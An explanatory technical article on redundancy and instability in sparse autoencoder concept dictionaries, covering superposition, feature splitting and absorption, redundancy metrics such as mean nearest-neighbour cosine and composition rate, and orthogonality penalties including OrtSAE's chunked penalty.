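# Regularisers for diversity and temporal stability in learned concept dictionaries of neural networks

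## What are concept dictionaries, and how do they become redundant or unstable?

A concept dictionary is a large set of directions in a neural network's activation space, the space of numerical vectors that pass between the network's layers. Ideally each direction stands for one concept, such as French text, a comma or the name of a city, so that researchers can describe the network's internal state at a given moment as a short list of concepts. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does by breaking down its internal computation. Researchers usually find the directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train on recorded activations of the network under study.

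Such dictionaries are often redundant or unstable. They are redundant when several directions carry overlapping information. One kind of instability occurs when the dictionary changes although nothing of interest has changed, for instance when researchers repeat the training from different random starting values.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Single neurons would be a simpler unit of analysis, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Knowing that such a neuron is active therefore tells a reader little about the input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

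The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties, called features, than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each feature $i$ has its own direction $W_i$, so that an activation vector is a sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network that uses these can store many more features, but they interfere, because one active feature looks like slight activity in others. If features are sparse, meaning rarely active, they seldom interfere, and the network's non-linear steps can filter out much of the remaining noise.

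Elhage and colleagues showed the effect by training a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites, and at 90 per cent it kept all five in a pentagon. They cautioned that it was very unclear what carries over to real networks. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the general case as having far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features.

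Bricken and colleagues tried to build networks without superposition, but concluded that this does not give readable neurons either. Their counterexample is a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token (the word or word fragment that a language model reads and writes). If the neuron fires for one feature only, the prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. The polysemantic neuron therefore has the lower loss, even without superposition. This motivates the other strategy of leaving the network as it is and decomposing its activations afterwards.

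### The sparse autoencoder and its variants

An SAE takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ of length $d$, encodes it into $m$ numbers, with $m$ usually much larger than $d$, and rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ from them:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

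ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each of the $m$ units is called a latent. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ detects a pattern in the activation vector. The latent then adds its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, called its decoder direction, to the reconstruction in proportion to its activity. The decoder directions together form the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained such SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

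They called the latents "features", and many papers still do. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) distinguish latents from features in *A is for Absorption*, because a latent may not capture a feature of the network.

In the basic SAE the training loss has two terms, one for reconstruction and one for sparsity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1$$

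The second term, the L1 penalty, adds up the activations of all latents. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that an SAE trained without this penalty could reconstruct its input but fail to separate anything meaningful. A larger $\lambda$ turns off more latents, which makes the codes easier to read but loses information and worsens the reconstruction.

L1 is a proxy for L0, the average number of latents active on one input. It penalises the size of activations as well as their number, so it pulls every positive activation towards zero. Training can also lower the penalty without reducing the number of active latents, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. Resetting each decoder direction to unit length after every training step prevents this, which is the reason *Llama Scope* (2024) gives for doing so.

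TopK SAEs drop the penalty. The encoder in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) keeps the $K$ largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the reconstruction term and the experimenter chooses L0 directly. But a fixed $K$ gives a simple input as many latents as a complicated one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) therefore applies the limit to a whole batch. From $B$ inputs the SAE keeps the $B \times K$ largest activations, so an input may get more or fewer than $K$. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, an input's code should not depend on the other inputs in the batch.

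### How sparsity distorts concepts

All these variants assume that a code with fewer active latents is easier to interpret. This is often true, but it fails in at least three ways.

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one general concept into several narrower latents. In Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, one latent fired on text in base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. A dictionary eight times as large had three base64 latents: one fired mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on strings that encode ASCII text.

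Feature composition is the merging of independent concepts into one latent, such as "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle". The incentive is that fewer latents are active for each object. With five colours and four shapes, a dictionary of separate concepts needs nine latents and activates two per object, while a dictionary of combinations needs twenty but activates only one. A larger dictionary has room for the extra latents, so more capacity tends to make the problem worse.

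In feature absorption, which is less visible, a general latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent fires instead. In a public SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fires on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", which has its own latent. Switching off the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's ability to name the first letter. This effect disappeared once they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction, so the "short" latent was carrying the first-letter information.

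Chanin and colleagues do not consider splitting necessarily a fault, since the narrower latents remain easy to identify. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, object that the dictionary then lacks the general concept, which the network may well use. Both papers consider absorption harmful, since a latent with a hidden exception misleads anyone who relies on it as a detector.

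### Why training arrives at absorption

To find the cause, Chanin and colleagues built a test case with four known features, at right angles to one another in a 50-dimensional space, each with strength 1 when active. Feature 0 fired with probability 0.25 and the other three with probability 0.05 each. They used 100 million samples to train an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four, with one latent for each.

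They then allowed feature 1 to fire only when feature 0 did, just as "short" can occur only where "starts with S" is also true. They changed nothing else, and feature 1's overall rate stayed at 0.05. The latent for feature 0 then fired only when feature 1 was absent, and the other latent's decoder direction became a mixture of features 0 and 1. The two independent features were recovered as cleanly as before. Superposition cannot have caused this, because four features in 50 dimensions involve no superposition.

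The same paper includes a short proof of why this pays. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the parent's direction and $\mathbf{v}$ the child's, both of unit length, and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent latent has encoder row $\mathbf{u} - \delta\mathbf{v}$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{u}$. The child latent has encoder row $\mathbf{v}$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{v} + \delta\mathbf{u}$. If only the parent feature is present, the activations are 1 and 0 and the reconstruction is $\mathbf{u}$. If both are present, the activations are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

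$$(1-\delta)\mathbf{u} + (\mathbf{v} + \delta\mathbf{u}) = \mathbf{u} + \mathbf{v}$$

So reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. The expected sparsity cost is not constant:

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that the parent is present alone. The cost falls steadily as absorption grows. With the toy model's rates, $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, it goes from 0.30 to 0.25.

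The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1, which many SAEs forbid, but silencing the parent latent still lowers the sparsity penalty when directions have unit length. The child latent must then fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the penalty on an input with both features, $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, falls from 2 at $\delta=0$ to about 1.41 at $\delta=1$. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a post on the same experiment, reports that on an input with both features, one trained latent fired at 1.42 and the other three were silent.

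Absorption also occurs in less tidy hierarchies. When the parent's strength varied a little from sample to sample, its latent fired weakly on joint occurrences, at about 0.20, and not at all if the parent was weaker than usual. When the child appeared without its parent 5 per cent of the time, a mild L1 penalty left the parent latent at 0.61 on joint occurrences, and a stronger penalty turned it off. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern without L1, in a BatchTopK SAE trained on twelve features, with $K$ = 2 according to their text (a figure caption gives 12, which would remove the pressure to use fewer latents). Under a fixed budget of active latents, using one fewer for a pair of features leaves one more to reconstruct something else.

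Absorption produces redundancy as well as gaps, because the decoder direction of every child that has absorbed the parent includes the parent's direction. Splitting has a similar effect, since a latent for commas and a latent for full stops each partly represent "punctuation mark". Bussmann and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues' finding that when an SAE's dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts.

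Their own remedy, the Matryoshka SAE, changes the loss. It takes a series of nested dictionary sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ and requires the first $m_1$ latents to reconstruct the input on their own, then the first $m_2$, and so on:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\| \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m_i} \big\|_2^2$$

plus an auxiliary term standard in TopK training. A small group of latents reconstructs best if it covers broad concepts, so these tend to settle early in the order and specific ones later. Chanin and colleagues' example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the parent latent lies in the first group and the child latent outside it. When both features occur, the first group alone can produce only $(1-\delta)\mathbf{u}$, and its squared error is $1+\delta^2$. Absorption, which cost nothing in reconstruction before, now costs $\delta^2$ at every joint occurrence.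 The protection depends on a boundary between the two latents. If the sizes are fixed and both latents fall in the same group, no term in the loss separates them; Bussmann and colleagues also describe a version that draws the sizes at random for each batch, which moves the boundaries about.

### Three meanings of stability

Researchers use "stable" for three properties of a dictionary that have little to do with one another.

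Stability across seeds, or seed consistency, is the extent to which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn the same latents. This is not strictly a temporal property, but it is what most papers on "stable" dictionaries measure. *Position* (2025), a paper on feature consistency in SAEs, argues that mechanistic interpretability should make it a priority. Redundancy is one plausible cause of inconsistency. If an SAE can split a concept in several ways at nearly the same loss, two runs may well split it differently. Bricken and colleagues offered this as one explanation for latents that had no close match in a second dictionary, but they had also retrained the underlying network, so differences between the networks were another possible explanation. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training does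 not guarantee the same latents from one run to the next.

Stability across training means a lack of drift, which can occur in the network or in the dictionary. The network's features may shift as its own training continues, and the dictionary's directions shift as the SAE trains. Studies such as *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), which uses TopK SAEs to trace how a language model's internal representations develop, depend on distinguishing drift from noise. Training a fresh SAE at each stage of the network's training makes this difficult, because differences between seeds are mixed in with real change.

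Stability across a sequence, or temporal smoothness, describes how steadily a trained dictionary's latents activate as a language model reads a text or an image generator removes noise step by step. A latent's activation may persist or flicker. The SAE equations above encode each vector without regard to its position or neighbours. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives the prior implied by BatchTopK, under which the codes of different samples are independent draws from one distribution. This is an odd assumption for text, where a topic or a language can last for pages. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead learns a separate timescale for each feature. Smoothness is not desirable for every latent. A latent for French text should stay active through a French paragraph, but a latent for commas should switch on and off, and it may do so in exactly the same way under every seed.

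### What a regulariser does, and what it costs

A regulariser is an addition to the training procedure that favours some solutions for reasons other than how well they fit the data. Often it is a penalty, an extra term $\mu R$ in the loss, where $R$ measures an unwanted property and $\mu$ sets the penalty's weight. It can also be a hard constraint, such as TopK's limit on active latents. The L1 term is itself a regulariser, and the penalties meant to repair SAEs are meant to correct its side effects.

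Adding a requirement to training usually raises the reconstruction error. Training on reconstruction alone would, if it worked perfectly, find the smallest possible error, so an additional requirement can at best leave the error unchanged. Researchers report this increase as a fall in explained variance, the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction accounts for.

In the absorption example, every value of $\delta$ reconstructs the input perfectly, so a penalty that forces $\delta$ to 0 leaves reconstruction unchanged but raises the average number of active latents for the pair from 0.25 to 0.30. In an SAE with a fixed number of active latents, those extra activations must displace others, which makes reconstruction worse. A comparison between a regularised and an ordinary SAE therefore means little unless both have the same L0.

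No single penalty strength suits every pair of features. Suppose the extra term is $\mu\delta$. Absorption reduces the L1 term by $\lambda p_{11}\delta$, so the penalty prevents it only if $\mu$ is larger than $\lambda p_{11}$. A weak penalty would prevent absorption in pairs of features that rarely occur together, but not in pairs that often do.

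## How is redundancy in a dictionary measured?

Researchers cannot directly observe how much information a dictionary's latents share, so they use proxies such as the angles between decoder directions, how well a second SAE can compress those directions, or how many latents together detect a known concept. These proxies can give conflicting results, and a dictionary that has learned nothing can score well on several of them.

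### Angles between decoder directions

In a two-dimensional space, a network might represent "red" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1). An SAE could have a latent for each and a third for "red square", with direction (0.71, 0.71). The cosine of the angle between two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 0 for "red" and "square" but 0.71 for "red square" and either of the others. Each latent therefore has a cosine of 0.71 with its nearest neighbour.

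A common redundancy metric is the average of these nearest-neighbour values. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, which proposes a penalty on similar directions, compute it for a dictionary of $m$ latents with decoder directions $\mathbf{w}_i$ as

$$\bar{s} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_m}{m}, \qquad \text{where } s_i \text{ is the largest cosine between } \mathbf{w}_i \text{ and any other direction}$$

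The example scores 0.71, and it would score 0 without the "red square" latent. Absorption can produce the same geometry, so the metric detects overlap but doesn't identify its cause. A "short" latent that has fully absorbed "starts with S" also has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the general latent.

The mean cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbour can also improve when the dictionary gets worse. Suppose a dictionary represents three colours and three shapes, all at right angles to one another, with one latent for each of the six concepts and one for each of the nine colour-shape combinations. The mean is 0.71. Deleting the six single-concept latents lowers it to 0.50, because the closest remaining pairs, such as "red square" and "red circle", share only one concept. If only "red square", "blue circle" and "green triangle" remain, the mean is 0, even though every latent merges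 two independent concepts.

Since only the nearest neighbour counts, a latent with one close neighbour scores the same as a latent with fifty. The clustering coefficient takes more of the arrangement into account. Korznikov and colleagues draw a graph with one node per latent and an edge between any two latents whose cosine exceeds a threshold, and then calculate

$$C = \frac{3 \times \text{number of triangles}}{\text{number of connected triples}}$$

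A connected triple is three nodes with at least two edges between them, and a triangle has all three edges. $C$ is high when a latent's neighbours also resemble one another, as expected if a concept has split into many narrow versions. $C$ depends strongly on the threshold, so Korznikov and colleagues use ten thresholds and relate $C$ to the graph's edge density, the share of possible edges that exist.

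When dictionaries are compared at equal edge density, though, the coefficient $C$ doesn't depend on the overall size of the cosines, so halving every cosine would leave it unchanged. It also misses the simplest case of composition. With a threshold of 0.5, "red square" is connected to both "red" and "square", but these aren't connected to each other, so there is no triangle and $C$ is 0.

### Why random directions score well

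In a space of $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The activations of Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so the typical cosine is about 0.02. Among $m$ random directions, the cosine between one direction and its nearest neighbour is a little under $\sqrt{2 \ln m / d}$, or about 0.09 for a dictionary of 65,536 latents. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on another penalty for SAEs, measured 0.33 in BatchTopK SAEs of that size on Gemma-2-2B.

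A dictionary of random directions would score much better on mean cosine than a trained one, even though it contains no concepts. Korznikov and colleagues report that their penalty brings the mean cosine close to the level of random initialisation. This confirms that the penalty spreads the directions out, but a penalty that destroyed the dictionary would give the same result. Other measurements, such as explained variance at the same L0, are needed to show that the penalty did not destroy it.

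Unused latents can also make a dictionary look less redundant than it is. If a dictionary has a mean cosine of 0.71, doubling its size with random directions that never fire lowers the mean to about 0.40 but leaves every reconstruction unchanged.

The random level also depends on the setting. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, 65,536 random directions would average about 0.15 instead of 0.09. A raw cosine of 0.15 therefore indicates no overlap in GPT-2 small but some overlap in the network where the random level is 0.09. A high value is better evidence than a low one, but it does not prove that the SAE is at fault, since the network itself may store related concepts in similar directions.

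### The composition rate, and a second use of the word

A more direct test for merged concepts is to try to decompose the latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) did this by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first instead of on a network's activations. The first SAE had 49,152 latents and was trained on activations from GPT-2 small. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and reconstructed each direction from about four of them.

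The meta-SAE decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of the meta-latents active on a given latent and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. The meta-SAE explained 55.47 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions.

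Korznikov and colleagues use this last quantity as a score, the composition rate. If $\hat{\mathbf{w}}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of direction $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$ is the average direction, it is

$$\text{composition rate} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|\mathbf{w}_i - \hat{\mathbf{w}}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|\mathbf{w}_i - \bar{\mathbf{w}}\|^2}$$

A low composition rate means that the dictionary's directions are hard to break down into meta-latents. The rate can reveal redundancy that the mean cosine understates. In the dictionary of nine colour-and-shape combinations, each direction can be rebuilt exactly from two of six meta-latents, so the composition rate is 1, although the mean cosine is only 0.50.

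But the rate responds to anything that makes the directions compressible. A dictionary that contained every direction four times would also score 1 with a meta-SAE a quarter of its size, even if none of its latents mixed concepts. A realistic minimum is also above 0. Korznikov and colleagues use a meta-SAE with a quarter as many latents as the SAE under test, so it could in principle copy a quarter of the directions exactly. That alone would explain about 25 per cent of the variance, even for random directions. They measured 0.490 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, so perhaps half of this figure is unrelated to composition. The rate also cannot be compared across studies, because meta-SAE sizes differ. Leask and colleagues' meta-SAE had only one latent for every 21 directions.

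Jin and colleagues use "composition" for a different metric, the average nearest-neighbour cosine. The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. In Korznikov and colleagues' results on Llama-3-8B, a ReLU SAE looked worse than a BatchTopK SAE by mean cosine (0.517 against 0.327) but better by composition rate (0.413 against 0.461).

### Absorption and splitting on known concepts

None of these metrics uses a concept identified in advance. In *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) follow Chanin and colleagues in using the first letters of tokens as known concepts, because the right answer is always available. For each letter, they train a linear classifier, called a probe, on the network's activations and treat the probe's direction $\mathbf{p}$ as the true direction of the feature.

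The next step is to find the latent that is most useful for recognising the letter. A second latent is added if it raises the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts both misses and false alarms) by more than 0.03, and further latents are added by the same rule, up to ten in total. These are the letter's main latents, and their number is the number of splits.

The absorption score measures how much of the letter the main latents leave to others. Latent $i$, with activation $a_i$ and a decoder direction of length 1, contributes $c_i = a_i\,(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{p})$ along the probe's direction. The score for one token is

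$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} c_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} c_i + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} c_i}$$

A token scores 0 unless the probe detects the letter and the main latents contribute less along $\mathbf{p}$ than the network's own activation does. The absorption rate is the average score over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

In Chanin and colleagues' model of absorption, the score for a joint occurrence is exactly $\delta$, the degree of absorption. The average score does not show how absorption is distributed across tokens. A rate of 0.05 could come from a latent that is silent on 5 per cent of the tokens where it should fire, with other latents taking over completely, or from one that fires on every token at 95 per cent of the proper strength, with other latents supplying the rest. The second case would hardly matter, but someone using the first latent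 as a detector would miss the tokens where it is silent.

Karvonen and colleagues dropped one requirement of Chanin and colleagues' original test, that switching off the absorbing latent should harm the network's spelling. This effect vanishes in later layers because the network has by then moved the information to another token's position. Without the requirement, researchers can test every layer, but a high score no longer shows that the network uses the information the absorbing latent carries.

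The published settings are also permissive. The procedure can set a minimum similarity between an absorbing latent and the probe, a minimum share of the letter's signal and a maximum number of absorbing latents, but the benchmark's values for all three exclude nothing. Once the main latents fall short, any active latent with a positive contribution counts as absorbing, even if its overlap with the letter is accidental.

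The number of splits has little room to vary. Jin and colleagues trained five BatchTopK SAEs with different seeds and found an average of 1.10 main latents per letter, which means that two or three of the 26 letters had a second latent. A difference of 0.05 between two methods amounts to about one letter. What counts as splitting also depends on the 0.03 threshold. If a letter's tokens were divided among many latents that each improved the F1 score by only 0.01, none would be counted with the main latent, and their contributions would appear as absorption.

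Unlike the mean cosine, the absorption rate does not reward random directions, because no single random latent would carry most of a letter's signal. However, it tests a narrow range of concepts. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests with labelled concepts examine only a small fraction of an SAE's latents, and results for 26 letters reveal little about how a dictionary treats, for instance, emotions or legal terms. The result also depends on the network, because a small model may represent spelling too weakly for the test to work. For most SAE types, absorption rises with dictionary size and falls as L0 increases, so a fair comparison must hold both constant.

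### Comparison with another dictionary

Researchers can also ask how much of a dictionary is missing from another one. Leask and colleagues classify a latent of a larger SAE as novel if its highest cosine with any latent of a smaller SAE is below a threshold $\theta$:

$$\max_j \cos\big(\mathbf{w}^{\text{large}}_i, \mathbf{w}^{\text{small}}_j\big) < \theta$$

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of 768 and 1,536 latents on GPT-2 small. In the larger SAE, 657 latents (43 per cent) had no close match in the smaller one. The rest overlapped with something the smaller SAE already had.

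The share depends heavily on $\theta$, which has no standard value. Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma-2-2B after exploring the data, while Korznikov and colleagues call a latent unique only if every cosine is below 0.2. One latent in the 1,536-latent SAE responds to "make sure" and has a cosine of about 0.3 with the closest latents in the smaller SAE. It is novel under Leask and colleagues' threshold for GPT-2 but not unique under Korznikov and colleagues' threshold.

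A latent may also lack a match because it is noise. Nearly all random directions in 2,304 dimensions would count as unique, even at a threshold of 0.2. Leask and colleagues guard against this by adding individual latents from the larger SAE to the smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent adds missing information, and if it gets worse, the combined SAE now represents the same thing twice. In the GPT-2 pair, latents with a cosine below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction and those above it tended to worsen it. This justifies the threshold better than the shape of a histogram does.

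Pan, Wang and Lei, in *Beyond Sparsity*, a paper that uses dropout to make SAEs more diverse, turn the comparison round. Their feature coverage score is the share of directions in a reference bank that have a close match in the SAE:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{m'}\sum_{i=1}^{m'} \mathbb{1}\Big(\max_j \cos(\mathbf{w}'_i, \mathbf{w}_j) > \tau\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}'_i$ is one of the bank's $m'$ directions, $\tau$ is a threshold, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With a reasonably high threshold, random directions would cover almost none of the bank. But the score depends on the quality of the bank, and it does not penalise duplicates, because a direction in the bank counts once whether one latent matches it or ten do.

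Two further measures concern what the latents mean. Pan and colleagues represent the latents' written descriptions as embeddings, vectors that place similar texts close together, and collect them in a matrix $\tilde{V}$. The semantic volume is $\log\det(\tilde{V}^{\top}\tilde{V} + \epsilon I)$, where the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite. It grows as the descriptions spread over more directions. The effective rank uses the matrix's singular values, which give the spread along each independent direction. Scaled so that they add up to 1, they are $\tilde{\sigma}_i$, and

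$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \tilde{\sigma}_i \ln \tilde{\sigma}_i\Big)$$

If the spread is equal in $r$ directions, this equals $r$. For the directions in the example above, it is 2 for "red" and "square" and 1.97 once "red square" is added. Duplicating every latent would leave it unchanged, so it measures a dictionary's breadth but not how efficiently the latents achieve it.

Comparing latents' descriptions can reveal repetition that a reader would notice. Pan and colleagues show two latents both described as "words ending in 'ing'", and report that only 85 per cent of the latents in standard TopK SAEs are unique. They also point out that such duplicates can each get a good interpretability score, which makes the dictionary look better than it is. However, a vague description may fit two different latents, and a language model may describe the same behaviour in two ways.

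### Overlapping directions and overlapping activations

Two latents can also overlap by firing on the same inputs. One way to measure this is to record each latent's activations over the same set of inputs and take the cosine similarity between the two activation vectors. This value can differ from the cosine similarity between their decoder directions.

The similarity between two latents' directions can differ widely from the similarity between their activations, as Chanin and colleagues' toy model shows. In the model, the parent feature fires in 25 per cent of samples and the child in 5 per cent, always with the parent. If each latent represents its own feature, their directions are at right angles, but their activations have a cosine of $0.05/\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.05} \approx 0.45$. Full absorption stops the latents from firing together by making their directions overlap, so the cosine between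 their activations falls to 0 and the cosine between their directions rises to 0.71.

Frequent joint firing is therefore not a fault in itself. In the ideal case described by Jin and colleagues, a general latent and a second latent orthogonal to it are both active on the same samples because each contributes something different. A metric that treated all joint firing as redundancy would give a better score to the dictionary with absorption.

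Leask and colleagues found that the two kinds of similarity were closely related for pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, where one accounted for 87 per cent of the variance in the other. But the latents in each pair came from two separately trained SAEs, so both could respond to the same concept. Within one SAE, the relation may not hold, because training for sparsity makes latents with similar directions less likely to fire together. The finding also does not cover cosines below 0.5, where many of the nearest neighbours in a typical BatchTopK SAE lie.

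*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* argues that an SAE can recover the right dictionary and reconstruct its data exactly without recovering the strengths of the underlying concepts. Metrics based on decoder directions miss this failure because they don't examine the encoder, which determines when a latent fires. For example, an SAE could have orthogonal decoder directions for "starts with S" and "short", and so a mean cosine of 0, but its "starts with S" latent might still not fire on "short".

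## How do orthogonality penalties work, and what do they change?

An orthogonality penalty is a term in an SAE's training loss that increases as decoder directions become more similar. It penalises having a "red square" latent alongside "red" and "square" latents, and it also penalises a "short" latent whose direction includes part of the "starts with S" direction. Published versions differ in which directions they compare, and this affects which faults they can correct.

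### The 2024 proposal

Demian Till proposed such a penalty in a forum post in 2024, out of concern that composite latents displace latents for rare concepts. Suppose a network has two common features and a rare one, and the SAE has three latents. The SAE could devote one latent to each feature, or it could use one for the first common feature alone, one for the second alone and one for both together. When the two common features coincide, the second arrangement activates one latent instead of two. If the third feature is rare enough, this gain in sparsity outweighs the error from never representing it. A fourth latent may not help, because the SAE can use it for the same two common features in different proportions.

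Till's penalty was the sum of the absolute cosines between all pairs of decoder directions. He chose the decoder because an encoder row must also keep its latent inactive when another latent activates in its place. In an example from the discussion of his post, feature A is (0, 1) and feature B is (1, 0). An SAE with encoder rows (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1) and biases 0, −1 and 0 activates only the first latent for A alone, only the second for A and B together, and only the third for B alone. No two encoder rows have a positive cosine, so the encoder shows no sign of overlap, but the decoder direction for the second latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the other two.

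In trained SAEs, a latent's encoder row also differs from its decoder direction. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean cosine of only 0.57 between the two. The cosine is higher for latents that have no similar neighbours.

Till suggested using the penalty to test the assumption behind it, that the network's features are close to orthogonal. If they are, the penalty should barely worsen reconstruction and should free latents for concepts that an ordinary SAE misses. If they are not, reconstruction should get much worse. A commenter ran a first trial on a one-layer language model, with 8,192 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. The commenter's penalty summed the mean cosine, the mean nearest-neighbour cosine and the single largest cosine. The reconstruction score was 0.846 without the penalty and 0.828 with it, while L0 rose from about 17 to about 18.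 The penalty therefore worsened reconstruction slightly, though a little more than the scores suggest, because the penalised SAE used about one more latent per input. The commenter did not report whether the composite latents had disappeared.

A larger trial would have required too much computation, because a dictionary of 65,536 latents has about 2.1 billion pairs and training would have to compare all of them at every step.

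### How OrtSAE computes its penalty

Korznikov and colleagues avoid most of these comparisons by sampling. At each training step, OrtSAE randomly divides the latents into $K$ chunks of equal size. Within each chunk it finds every latent's largest cosine with another member, squares it, and averages the results:

$$L_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|C_k|} \sum_{i \in C_k} \Big( \max_{j \in C_k,\, j \neq i} \cos(\mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{w}_j) \Big)^2$$

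Here $C_k$ is the set of latents in chunk $k$. The loss adds this penalty, weighted by $\gamma = 0.25$, to the reconstruction error and the usual auxiliary term for reviving latents that have stopped firing. OrtSAE otherwise follows BatchTopK, so it needs no L1 term.

If a chunk held only the latents "red", "square" and "red square", each one's largest cosine with another latent would be 0.71. These squared cosines would average 0.5, and the penalty would add 0.125 to the loss.

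Squaring the cosines concentrates the penalty on close neighbours, so a cosine of 0.7 contributes 49 times as much as a cosine of 0.1. But the force that separates two directions depends on the slope of the penalty. If the angle between them is $\theta$, the slope of $\cos^2\theta$ has size $\sin 2\theta$, which is largest at 45 degrees. This is the angle between "red square" and "red", and between a parent latent and a child latent that has fully absorbed it. The slope is zero at right angles, where the directions need no further separation, but it is also zero for exact duplicates, so the penalty cannot separate them until something else moves them slightly apart.

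OrtSAE also uses the largest signed cosine, so it does not penalise opposite directions, whereas Till's absolute values would penalise them heavily. This is sensible if networks store some features in opposite directions, as Elhage and colleagues' toy network did.

Comparing latents only within chunks reduces the computation. Korznikov and colleagues set the number of chunks, $K$, to the number of latents divided by 8,192, so each chunk stays the same size as the dictionary grows. Doubling the dictionary doubles the number of comparisons instead of quadrupling it. With 65,536 latents, there are eight chunks and an eighth as many comparisons as in the full calculation.

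The drawback is that the penalty pushes two near-duplicates apart only when they land in the same chunk. Each chunk holds 8,192 of the 65,536 latents, so this happens on about one step in eight. Training on 500 million tokens in batches of 2,048 takes about 244,000 steps, so the two share a chunk about 30,000 times. On the other steps, the penalty pushes each latent away from the closest neighbour in its own chunk, which is usually much less similar, so the push is weak.

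Korznikov and colleagues tested whether comparing each pair of features less often would be enough by varying the number of chunks from 4 to 64, at an L0 of 70. Explained variance stayed at 0.77 to 0.78, but the mean nearest-neighbour cosine rose from 0.10 with 4 chunks to 0.20 with 64, and absorption rose from 0.15 to 0.20. With 64 chunks, a given pair falls in the same chunk only about 3,800 times, yet the mean cosine was below that of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Computing the penalty on every fifth step, with $\gamma$ five times as large, gave results within 1 to 2 per cent of the original.

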